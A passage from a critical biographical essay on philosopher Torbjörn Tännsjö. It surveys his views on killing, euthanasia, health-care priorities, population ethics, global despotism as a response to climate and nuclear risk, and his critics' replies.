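He nevertheless looked to terminal sedation for a compromise in the euthanasia debate. In this practice, doctors keep a dying patient unconscious until death, often without giving food or fluids. The title of a paper he published in 2000 asks whether it could be such a compromise. He then edited a collection, *Terminal Sedation* (2004), whose subtitle, "Euthanasia in Disguise?", expresses the opposing worry.

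The answer depends on what one thinks is wrong with euthanasia. Many opponents believe that a doctor must never intend a patient's death, but may relieve pain even if she foresees that doing so will shorten the patient's life. They can accept sedation if the aim is relief and the patient dies of the disease. The case is less clear when the doctor also withholds fluids, because this isn't needed to relieve an unconscious patient's suffering. For a hedonistic utilitarian, a sedated patient's last days contain neither happiness nor suffering, so it makes no difference to her whether she is asleep or dead.

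Sedation could work as a compromise because the two sides can support it without agreeing on why it is permissible. It might have spared Tännsjö's father the worst of his last weeks. But it does not help a patient who is not yet dying, and Jersild complains that Swedish doctors use it sparingly and that they, rather than the patient, make the decision. He hopes that Tännsjö will win the argument on this and on euthanasia for the terminally ill.

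### Three theories of killing

In 2001, Tännsjö published a Swedish book on the ethics of killing whose title means "Thou shalt sometimes kill!" *Taking Life* (2015) covers the subject in full. It applies three theories to trolley cases, murder, capital punishment, suicide, assisted death, abortion, war and the killing of animals, according to a summary by the Swedish Collegium for Advanced Study (SCAS, 2015).

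| Theory | Basic claim | What it implies about killing |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Some kinds of act are wrong in themselves | Nobody may intentionally kill an innocent human being |
| Libertarian rights theory | We own ourselves | We may kill ourselves, whatever this does to others, but may not murder even to prevent more murders |
| Utilitarianism | The best outcome decides | Any killing is right, even murder, if no alternative makes the world better |

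Tännsjö concludes that utilitarianism best explains the intuitions about killing that survive cognitive psychotherapy. Killing should be the hardest subject for the theory, since murder seems wrong in principle if anything is. He answers apparent counterexamples by separating right acts from good character, as he does in the trolley case with the big man.

Many people would rather combine the theories. They think we have strong reasons not to kill, to prevent deaths and to respect people's choices, and that we must weigh these reasons case by case. Tännsjö counts this as a fourth theory but gives it little attention. He says it is difficult to apply to real cases and impossible to apply to abstract ones, because it assigns no definite weights to the reasons. He thinks we should turn to it only if every theory that gives definite answers has failed.

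This is probably the weakest step in his argument. He is a moral realist looking for the true theory, and a theory can be true even if it is hard to apply. Utilitarianism is also hard to apply, since nobody can trace all the consequences of a killing. Tännsjö could answer that utilitarianism at least implies a definite verdict once the facts are given, so thought experiments can test it, while the weighing view can fit almost any verdict. That is a good reason to test the definite theories first, but it does not show that the weighing view is false, and neither does refuting two absolute theories.

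### Asking people about killing

Tännsjö also wanted to know what ordinary people think about killing. He got a grant from the Swedish Research Council and in February 1999 asked Statistics Sweden, the government's statistical agency, to run a survey. The agency's head refused after discussing the matter with its board. The agency told him it had little experience of gathering such sensitive data and feared reactions it could not handle from people who had suffered in war, were suicidal or had faced a difficult decision about abortion. The worry was reasonable, but a private firm later ran the survey.

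For *Taking Life* he commissioned further surveys of random samples of 1,000 people each in the United States, Russia and China. The Chinese survey met similar resistance at first. He and Henrik Ahlenius wrote up the trolley results in "Chinese and Westerners Respond Differently to the Trolley Dilemmas".

Abortion is a poor test across cultures, because people in China and the United States find it morally difficult and people in Sweden and Russia mostly do not. In trolley cases, philosophers expected that a majority everywhere would flip a switch that kills one person to save five, and that a majority would refuse to push someone to his death for the same result. Chinese respondents' greater reluctance to kill cast doubt on this. With samples of this size, chance is unlikely to explain a large gap, though translation might explain part of it.

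Tännsjö uses the surveys as part of the psychotherapy, to help people discover which of their reactions may come from their upbringing. He does not count the surveys as evidence for or against a theory.

Tännsjö also changed his mind about capital punishment. He grew up in a country where it is widely condemned and had always opposed it on principle. After studying how Americans, Russians and Chinese think about it, he decided that his opposition had been "utterly superficial". He now holds, roughly, that capital punishment is defensible if it deters murder, because a few executions would then save the victims and stop some people from becoming murderers. He finds it hard to tell whether it deters anyone. Even if it does in the American South, he thinks the effect might disappear under a decent welfare state, but he admits that this may be wishful thinking.

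A utilitarian should set a stricter condition. Executions would have to deter more murders than long prison sentences do, and this gain would have to outweigh the suffering of prisoners, including those wrongly convicted, and their families. Tännsjö's change of mind also shows how the psychotherapy can go wrong. Learning that other cultures accept executions shows that our horror may be a product of our culture, but the same may be true of their acceptance.

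*Filosofisk tröst* ("Philosophical consolation"), also from 2015, is about facing one's own death. Tännsjö rejects the comfort of an afterlife and the thought that life is so terrible that we are better off without it. He finds more promise in the philosophy of time, which he thinks allows us to die without being annihilated. He calls the wish simply to have more life for oneself egoistic, and says that careful thought can free people from it. This seems harsh, since wanting more of a good life need not harm anyone else.

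### Who should get scarce care?

Tännsjö told Marshall that even if utilitarianism succeeded on the ethics of killing, this would not vindicate it, because it also had to be compared with egalitarian rivals on questions of distribution. He addresses those questions in *Setting Health-Care Priorities* (2019). Nowak (2021), in *The Symposium on "Setting Health-Care Priorities" by Torbjörn Tännsjö*, lists the theories that the book treats as having valid implications for health care. One is utilitarianism, which Tännsjö allows might be combined with prioritarianism, the view that benefits for the badly off deserve extra weight. The list also includes maximin, which requires making the worst-off person as well off as possible (leximin breaks ties by considering the next worst off), and egalitarianism, which counts inequality as bad in itself.

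Tännsjö mainly argues that these theories largely agree about real priorities and that human irrationality stops us from following them. He thinks hospitals spend too much on prolonging the lives of old and very ill patients, sometimes with repeated, painful courses of chemotherapy that gain a few weeks. Psychiatry, meanwhile, lacks the money to give younger people a bearable life.

In this example the theories seem to agree. A young person with severe depression has more happiness to gain than a dying patient who gets three more weeks in pain. If we compare whole lives, the young person has probably also had less happiness so far, so a prioritarian or an egalitarian would help her too.

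But a hospital might have to choose between raising one patient's lifetime happiness from 10 to 11 and raising that of a hundred others from 50 to 60 each. A utilitarian would help the hundred, who gain 1,000 units in total, while someone who accepts maximin would help the single patient, because she is worst off. Health services face choices like this when they consider very expensive drugs for rare diseases. The agreement Tännsjö found therefore depends on which cases are typical.

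*Diametros* published a set of replies in 2021. Nielsen (2021), in *Defending Deontic Constraints and Prioritarianism*, was broadly sympathetic but defended moral limits on the pursuit of good results, and prioritarianism as a view in its own right, both of which he thought Tännsjö had undervalued. Another reply, *Setting Health-Care Priorities: A Reply to Tännsjö* (2021), distinguished general theories from principles of "local justice" specific to health care, and argued that the local principles do not always follow from the general ones. It also questioned the charge of irrationality, arguing that doctors may have psychological reasons for prolonging life pointlessly and that these reasons may matter morally. For instance, a doctor who keeps treating a dying patient out of loyalty may be wasting money, but patients may rightly value that loyalty.

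In *Setting Health-Care Priorities. What Ethical Theories Tell Us. A Response to My Critics*, Tännsjö (2021) maintained that he had covered all the relevant theories, but conceded that he should perhaps have discussed contractual ethics more carefully. In contractual ethics, the right principles are roughly those that people could agree to live by.

In late 2020 Tännsjö wrote in *Dagens Nyheter* that the pandemic had exposed Sweden's lack of clear guidelines for choosing between lives. *Bevakning av ny information om bioetik med fokus på hälso- och sjukvårdsetik* (Chenik, 2020), a digest of bioethics news, listed his article alongside a report on intensive care at Karolinska. Inspectors had found that age limits in the hospital's guidance risked excluding patients who needed intensive care.

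Tännsjö has two proposals for reducing the shortage of organs. He would presume that people are willing to donate after death unless they sign a register of refusals. He would also have the authorities buy organs from living donors and distribute them to patients by need, regardless of their ability to pay. Jersild likes the register but doubts that any authority will agree to buy organs.

### "You should have kids"

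Tännsjö told Marshall that he has always enjoyed the media storms he causes, because they make people think about questions they would otherwise never have encountered. He has said, for example, that only a "fascistoid" ideology can justify the ban on doping in sport. His best-known controversy abroad came in 2015. Mediaite's *Vox Allegedly Spikes Op-Ed for 'Implying Opposition to Abortion'* quotes emails in which Dylan Matthews, an editor at the American news site Vox, asked him to contribute to a planned series of provocative or counterintuitive arguments. Tännsjö sent a defence of the Repugnant Conclusion, which Vox edited with him and then declined to run.

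Matthews told him that several editors feared readers would take the essay to oppose abortion rights and birth control, although they knew he did not intend this. Gawker then published it under the headline *Here's the Philosophy Essay Vox Found Too Upsetting to Publish*. Grist's *Are women obligated to have children* quoted a somewhat different explanation from Ezra Klein, Vox's editor-in-chief. Klein said he was very uncomfortable telling anyone that she had to bear child after child throughout her fertile years, and he did not think the essay argued well enough to support such a sweeping conclusion.

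Tännsjö, who defends free abortion, called the decision narrow-minded and was pleased that it had brought him more readers. His two positions are consistent because a utilitarian judges both laws and acts by their results, and forcing women to continue pregnancies could have very bad results even if having children is often right.

Klein had a better point about the argument. *Here's Why No One Cares About Modern Philosophy*, in Mother Jones, quoted a passage in which Tännsjö reasons that most people are happy on balance, that never existing would "deny them that happiness", and that we must therefore make the world as populous as we can. But people who never exist cannot be denied anything. The total view doesn't require that they can be, only that a world with more happiness is better.

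The Repugnant Conclusion ranks populations and does not itself imply that anyone should have children. To derive a duty from the ranking, one has to add that we must always bring about the best outcome and that more children would in fact produce it, after counting the burdens on parents, other people and the planet. The Philosophers' Magazine's *The Nonsense-On-Stilts Conclusion, Part I* confused the ranking with the duty and described the Repugnant Conclusion as a duty to have as many children as possible, a mistake that Tännsjö's essay had invited.

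### Memoirs and a prize

Tännsjö published *Vänsterdocenten*, the first volume of his memoirs, in 2017 and the second, *Etikprofessorn*, in 2018. The second mixes philosophy with stories about colleagues, some of whom had confided in him, and Jersild doubted that the public needed to know all of it. Jersild was amused that Tännsjö wants to abolish Sweden's royal academies as feudal relics yet admits he is sore that the academy of letters never elected him. He also thought that Tännsjö, who considers forbidden ideas and then recoils from them himself, does not realise how much more they frighten people who have not followed the reasoning. But he wrote that no other Swedish bioethicist gets as much space in public debate.

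In the magazine *Sans* in 2019, the conservative historian of ideas Svante Nordin found Tännsjö's views on abortion, euthanasia and similar questions consistently crazy but praised his honesty. In Nordin's view, Tännsjö tries to show that his opponents are wrong rather than bad people, and so he sets out their arguments fairly clearly.

In December 2020 the Swedish National Council on Medical Ethics, which advises the government, gave Tännsjö its Ethics Prize. A year later it arranged a prize-winner's seminar for him in Stockholm.

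## World government, human survival and work since retirement, 2008 to 2026

Stockholm University dates Tännsjö's retirement to 2014. However, *Torbjörn Tännsjö*, the Swedish Collegium for Advanced Study's profile of him as a 2015–16 fellow, calls him a professor and gives 2016 as his expected retirement date. The university is probably right, since it employed him and recorded his retirement after it happened. He may have kept some duties until 2016, which would explain the difference.

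Tännsjö's known link to the Institute for Futures Studies (Institutet för framtidsstudier), a research institute in Stockholm, is Gustaf Arrhenius, who signed its 2019 activity report as head. The two are co-authors and for years regularly went to philosophy conferences in South Africa together. The posts Stockholm University lists for Tännsjö do not include one at the institute.

### A parliament for the world

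In *Global Democracy* (2008) Tännsjö argued for a world government answerable to the world's people. In a short article, also titled *Global democracy*, he named war, global injustice and environmental damage as problems that nation states cannot solve within their borders. He thought that bargaining between states would not solve them either. He told Marshall that each leader at a climate summit is supposed to concede as little as possible for her own country while urging the others to do more. He wanted "legislation, not negotiation". People everywhere would elect a world parliament, on the populist model he had defended since 1993, and the parliament would elect a government.

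Tännsjö proposed that the United Nations set up a parliamentary assembly and gradually become more democratic. Meanwhile, countries with safe borders would give up their own defences in return for security guarantees, and would supply forces to the UN under the Security Council's command. Eventually, voters would elect the assembly directly, and it would choose a world government to replace the Security Council and control all armed forces.

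Immanuel Kant rejected world government because he thought that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so that it becomes a "soulless despotism" and then collapses into anarchy. John Rawls agreed. Tännsjö replies that this may be true of some laws, and that a world government should leave those matters alone, but that no smaller authority can deal with global problems. His reply answers Kant's worry about weakening laws better than his worry about despotism, because a government that controls every army can decide for itself which matters to leave alone.

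About a year after the Vox affair, Tännsjö still told Marshall that it was not too late for global democracy. He warned that the world might otherwise end up under a global despotism, an undemocratic world government with a monopoly on force, which he called "not a nice prospect".

Tännsjö (2019) had lost faith in the plan, calling it "overly naïve" in *Global Democracy and the Resort to Despotism*. He now thought the problem that makes a world government necessary also makes it hard to establish. Every country might be safer if all disarmed, but none wants to give up its forces until it is confident the rest will. The plan might work over many centuries, but he thought global warming left far too little time.

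### Hoping for a despot

Tännsjö, in *From despotism to democracy* (2023), drew the conclusion he had once warned against. The Swedish edition followed a year later. Tännsjö (2024), in *Från despoti till demokrati*, wrote that the idea had made him truly sad when it first came to him, but that he had begun to find it promising while working on the book. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Global warming and nuclear war threaten human civilisation, and perhaps all sentient life on earth.
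2. Sovereign states will not remove these threats by agreement, because each of them gains by leaving the sacrifices to others.
3. Only a world state can legislate for everyone and take control of all weapons.
4. A democratic world state would take too long to establish.
5. So we must put our hope in an enlightened global despotism, and replace it with a global democracy once it has saved us.

Step 2 relies on what the ecologist Garrett Hardin called the tragedy of the commons. Suppose each of a hundred equal countries can cut its emissions at a cost of 10, and its cuts bring benefits of 100, spread evenly over all the countries. A country that cuts pays 10 and gets back 1, so it does better not to cut, whatever the others do. If they all reason this way, nobody gains anything, although each would have gained 90 if they had all cut. Tännsjö thinks real governments are stuck in this position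 because politicians who put the world before their own citizens lose power.

States sometimes escape the dilemma. They agreed to phase out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, as Tännsjö discusses in the book, though far fewer industries depended on those gases than depend on fossil fuels. The dilemma would also disappear if clean energy became so cheap that a country gained by switching to it even if others didn't. Step 2 therefore rests more on a forecast about costs and politics than on logic, though that pessimistic forecast may still be right.

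The despotism would decide matters of the environment, war and peace, and global justice. Today's states would lose their sovereignty but continue to run local affairs, so democracies could still hold elections. Dictators could also stay in power locally, which Tännsjö regrets. He answers people who say they would never live under a despot by saying that most of the world already does. He cites the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research body that measures democracy, which found that 72 percent of the world's population lived in autocracies in 2022 and 13 percent in liberal democracies.

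This position is unusual even among supporters of world government. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, modern supporters have generally wanted to reform global institutions gradually rather than dismantle the system of sovereign states. Tännsjö claims Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell as predecessors, saying they saw a global despotism as the only realistic kind of world state.

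Tännsjö offers no plan for establishing a world government. He argues that almost every group that plans a revolution fails and that the revolutions that succeed take everyone by surprise, so people can reasonably hope for a revolution but cannot plan one. He places his hope in the climate crisis because it is slow and visible. In the abstract for a 2024 seminar at the University of Oslo, he wrote that warming, unlike other threats, "comes with a timeline", which makes political action possible at some last point.

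In 2019 he had described a darker outcome. If the damage from warming came over about fifty years, rich countries might close their borders to refugees while each government looked after its own citizens. Conflicts between states would then worsen until civilisation ended. This outcome seems at least as likely as a rescue.

### The odds of nuclear war

The other main threat is nuclear war, through a mistake, an accident or the madness of a leader. In an example from the book, which Tännsjö (2025) repeats, the probability of nuclear war is 10 percent a year. The probability of avoiding it for ten years is then 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 percent, so the probability of war within ten years is about 65 percent.

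The Swedish probability theorist Olle Häggström pointed out that this assumes the same probability every year. Tännsjö called the remark correct but gloomy, because he expects the risk to rise as warming makes life harder and the planet more crowded.

Tännsjö further claims that over time we approach certainty of a nuclear war. This is true if the annual risk stays at 10 percent, or at any other fixed level above zero, but the risk could also fall. If it started at 10 percent and halved every year, the chance of a nuclear war ever happening would be only about 19 percent.

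Uncertainty about the annual risk also affects estimates of the risk over a longer period. Suppose someone thinks that the annual risk is equally likely to be 20 percent or zero. She will put this year's risk at 10 percent. A constant annual risk of 10 percent would give a ten-year risk of about 65 percent, but she will put it at about 45 percent, because each peaceful year gives her more reason to believe that the annual risk is zero.

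An annual risk of 10 percent is probably too high. At that rate, the chance of avoiding nuclear war from 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, to 2024 would have been about 1 in 2,700. But Tännsjö can make his point with a much smaller number. At a constant 1 percent a year, the probability of nuclear war within a century is about 63 percent.

### Why early extinction would be the worst outcome

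Some philosophers deny that it matters when humanity ends. They argue that there will be a last generation whatever we do, and that people who never exist cannot complain. Tännsjö associates this argument with actualism, the view that only people who have existed, exist now or will actually exist count morally. On this view, we should make the end as painless as possible but need not postpone it.

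He answers with a thought experiment in which someone must conceive one of two children. The first will have a life just worth living and will be the last individual in the universe. The second will be very happy and will have many generations of happy descendants. An actualist has to say that either choice is permissible, since the first child would have no complaint. Tännsjö finds this absurd and thinks his utilitarianism best explains why choosing the first child is wrong.

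But his utilitarianism implies the Repugnant Conclusion, so he cannot rely on this explanation if that conclusion is false. He therefore acknowledges that his case for saving humanity depends on his earlier defence of the conclusion.

For this example, Tännsjö needs only the much weaker assumption that happy lives make the world better. The later generations are all very happy, so anyone who accepts this can prefer that they exist, as Parfit could while rejecting the Repugnant Conclusion. Tännsjö's argument depends more on that conclusion when he turns to our actual future, because he has argued that even comfortable lives are usually only just worth living. If so, most of the value of our survival comes from adding up a vast number of small surpluses of happiness, which is what Parfit objected to. Someone with a higher opinion of ordinary life can value survival without accepting the conclusion.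 Tännsjö (2025) was more optimistic in his summary of the book, writing that most people in the future will mostly have lives well worth living.

Pessimism is a greater danger to his position. Arthur Schopenhauer and, more recently, David Benatar argued that it would have been better for us never to have been born. If they are right about the balance of happiness and suffering, a utilitarian should welcome extinction. Tännsjö replies that evolution has probably made most sentient creatures fairly happy to be around most of the time, though he admits that this is highly speculative. Natural selection favours whatever helps a creature survive and reproduce, and fear and pain can do that as well as happiness can. He also rates ordinary lives so low that, if he has overestimated them even slightly, extinction could be an improvement.

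If Tännsjö is right about the balance, the stakes are enormous, since the earth may remain habitable for about a billion years. He thinks it would be right to impose heavy burdens on the present generation to save humanity. If a catastrophe left only a few survivors, saving them would be just as urgent, because they could rebuild civilisation and have descendants.

The same concern for new generations explains his worry about life extension, which he told Marshall was the one huge problem he saw in human enhancement. He expects that if people could live indefinitely, most would refuse to die even after their lives had become boring, and eventually there would be no room for new people.

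### The 2025 symposium

Three Swedish philosophers criticised the book in Filosofisk tidskrift's *Boksymposium • Torbjörn Tännsjös Från despoti till demokrati* (2025), and Tännsjö replied in the same issue. None of the three disputed that the threats are real.

Lars Bergström asked why a despot would solve the problems, or even try. In *Tännsjös recept för mänskligheten* ("Tännsjö's recipe for humanity"), Bergström (2025) imagined a ruling elite that decides it is too late to stop the warming and expects a terrible future. If it followed Tännsjö's utilitarianism, it might wipe out humanity to prevent the suffering. Tännsjö suspected that Bergström was hinting at pessimism about human life, and answered that life is normally worth living. That is a reason to think the elite would be mistaken, but it could still act on its mistake. Under a global despotism nobody else would have the power to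 stop it, and extinction could not be reversed.

Bergström also expected corruption, and perhaps a collapse into civil war like Yugoslavia's. Tännsjö hopes that people who unite to save humanity will do their best, at least at first, and points to the founders of the United States. He also says that people have become more peaceful over time, as Steven Pinker has argued, and blames the recent reversal on global warming and the crisis of the state system. The long-term trend is a reason to doubt that war is inevitable, but it also weakens the case for replacing the system of sovereign states, to the extent that this system has been peaceful.

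Emil Andersson (2025) pointed out that Tännsjö allows us to hope for unlikely things, so a treaty's being unlikely is no reason to give up hoping for one. Andersson argued that Tännsjö has to show that a global despotism is considerably more likely than a treaty, but found no argument for this. Such a despotism would require unidentified actors to take control of every army on earth, including all the nuclear arsenals.

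Tännsjö replied that a small group of conspirators can coordinate more easily than two hundred governments, and that individuals, unlike states, need not put their own interests first. He imagines an acute crisis with crowds in the streets, a silent majority ready to consent, and a few well-placed people who take the opportunity to act. This explains how such people might come to try, but gives much less reason to think they would succeed, because nuclear powers would have every reason to resist them. Tännsjö concedes that the attempt might itself set off the nuclear war. In the preface he only hoped for a despotism, but here he wrote that we should work for one when the time comes.

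Andersson's second objection concerned justice. Tännsjö thinks a world government could rely on an overlap between moral theories, since both utilitarians and followers of Rawls would usually help the worst off. Andersson argued that the overlap disappears once future generations are taken into account. A utilitarian would let today's poor suffer to invest in a larger and happier future population, whereas Rawls asks each generation only to save its fair share. Tännsjö doubts that we can do much more for future happiness than make sure there are people to enjoy it. He would even pass some of the costs on to later generations, who will owe us their existence and will probably be better off. That may be right for the climate transition, but a government that ruled for centuries would face many other decisions about how much to save.

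In *Vilket är det mest realiserbara sättet att lösa klimatkrisen?* ("Which is the most realisable way to solve the climate crisis?"), Eva Erman (2025) proposed a federation of strong democratic states, which she argued would be at least as stable as a despotism and much more attractive. She wrote that despots have rarely had the common good in mind, and that war has often broken out when one died or fell. Tännsjö was willing to keep the option open, but doubted that the great powers could work together, and mentioned Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The example of Xi partly misses her point, since China would not belong to a federation of democracies. Tännsjö could have made more of China's absence, because the federation could not legislate for China's emissions or control its weapons.

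She also asked what would happen if the despotism permanently blocked the way to democracy. Tännsjö does not expect it to give up power voluntarily. He thinks it will need an assembly to advise it and win acceptance for its laws, as the old Swedish diet of estates did, and that the assembly could gradually fight its way to real influence. National democracies often grew out of despotisms in this way, but national despots had foreign rivals and opponents who could flee abroad, which a world despot would not have.

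Other critics were harsher. In the magazine *Fokus*, Sten Widmalm compared the book to a Marxist-Leninist plan for moving from the dictatorship of the proletariat to communism. Tännsjö suggested that the kindest explanation was that Widmalm had not read it. In a debate at the 2024 book fair, the philosopher Åsa Wikforss said, perhaps jokingly, that she would rather be dead than live under a global despotism. Tännsjö was astonished and replied that nearly everyone in history has lived under some form of despotism, and that he does not think their lives were in vain. His answer is convincing if the choice is between despotism and extinction, but his critics in the symposium doubted that it is.

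In his later reply to Bergström's question about utilitarian politicians, Tännsjö imagines holding the deciding vote in parliament between a proposal he thinks best and a worse one that his party supports. He would sometimes vote with the party, because he respects the democratic system and does not want to endanger it, and hope that the majority learns from its mistake. If the party's proposal seemed catastrophically worse, he would vote against it.

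### Artificial intelligence and a textbook

Tännsjö has written little about AI. In the Swedish edition of his book he names "runaway" artificial intelligence and engineered pandemics among the newer reasons for wanting a world government, but the chapters that argue for one are about warming, war and justice. In his 2025 reply he also lists artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, with climate change and bioterrorism as threats that have been added to nuclear weapons since Einstein and Russell called for a world state. He does not explain there how AI might endanger humanity or what a world state should do about it. His argument about warming does not automatically apply to AI, because it assumes that a country barely notices the harm from its own emissions. A country that lost control of a powerful AI system might be among the first to suffer.

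Tännsjö gave more attention to AI and music. In *Kan AI komponera bra musik?* ("Can AI compose good music?"), an essay for *Fokus*, Tännsjö (2026) reconstructs the sceptics' argument. They hold that all good music expresses feelings, attitudes or beliefs, that only someone who has these can create music that expresses them, and that AI has none, so it cannot produce good music. Tännsjö, who plays the clarinet, accepts that the argument is valid but challenges its second premise. He distinguishes what a speaker means from what her words mean. A tourist in Italy who asks for "aqua calda" on a hot day wants cold water, but the words mean hot water. If music works in a similar way, a piece could express grief even though its composer felt none. A sceptic might answer that words get their meaning from shared conventions, and that it is less clear where music gets its meaning.

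In May 2026 Tännsjö wrote to an online philosophy group, in a message titled *Understanding Ethics and an special offer to give talks online* (2026), offering, "being retired and if invited", to lecture on topics from his textbook such as the Repugnant Conclusion. Edinburgh University Press had scheduled the fourth edition of the book, *Understanding Ethics* (Tännsjö, 2026), for 30 September 2026. It presents the main moral theories with the arguments for and against each. The third edition (Tännsjö, 2013) covered seven theories, including feminist ethics. The publisher's description of the new edition does not mention feminist ethics but adds particularism, the view that moral judgement does not depend on general principles. Tännsjö has opposed this view throughout his career.
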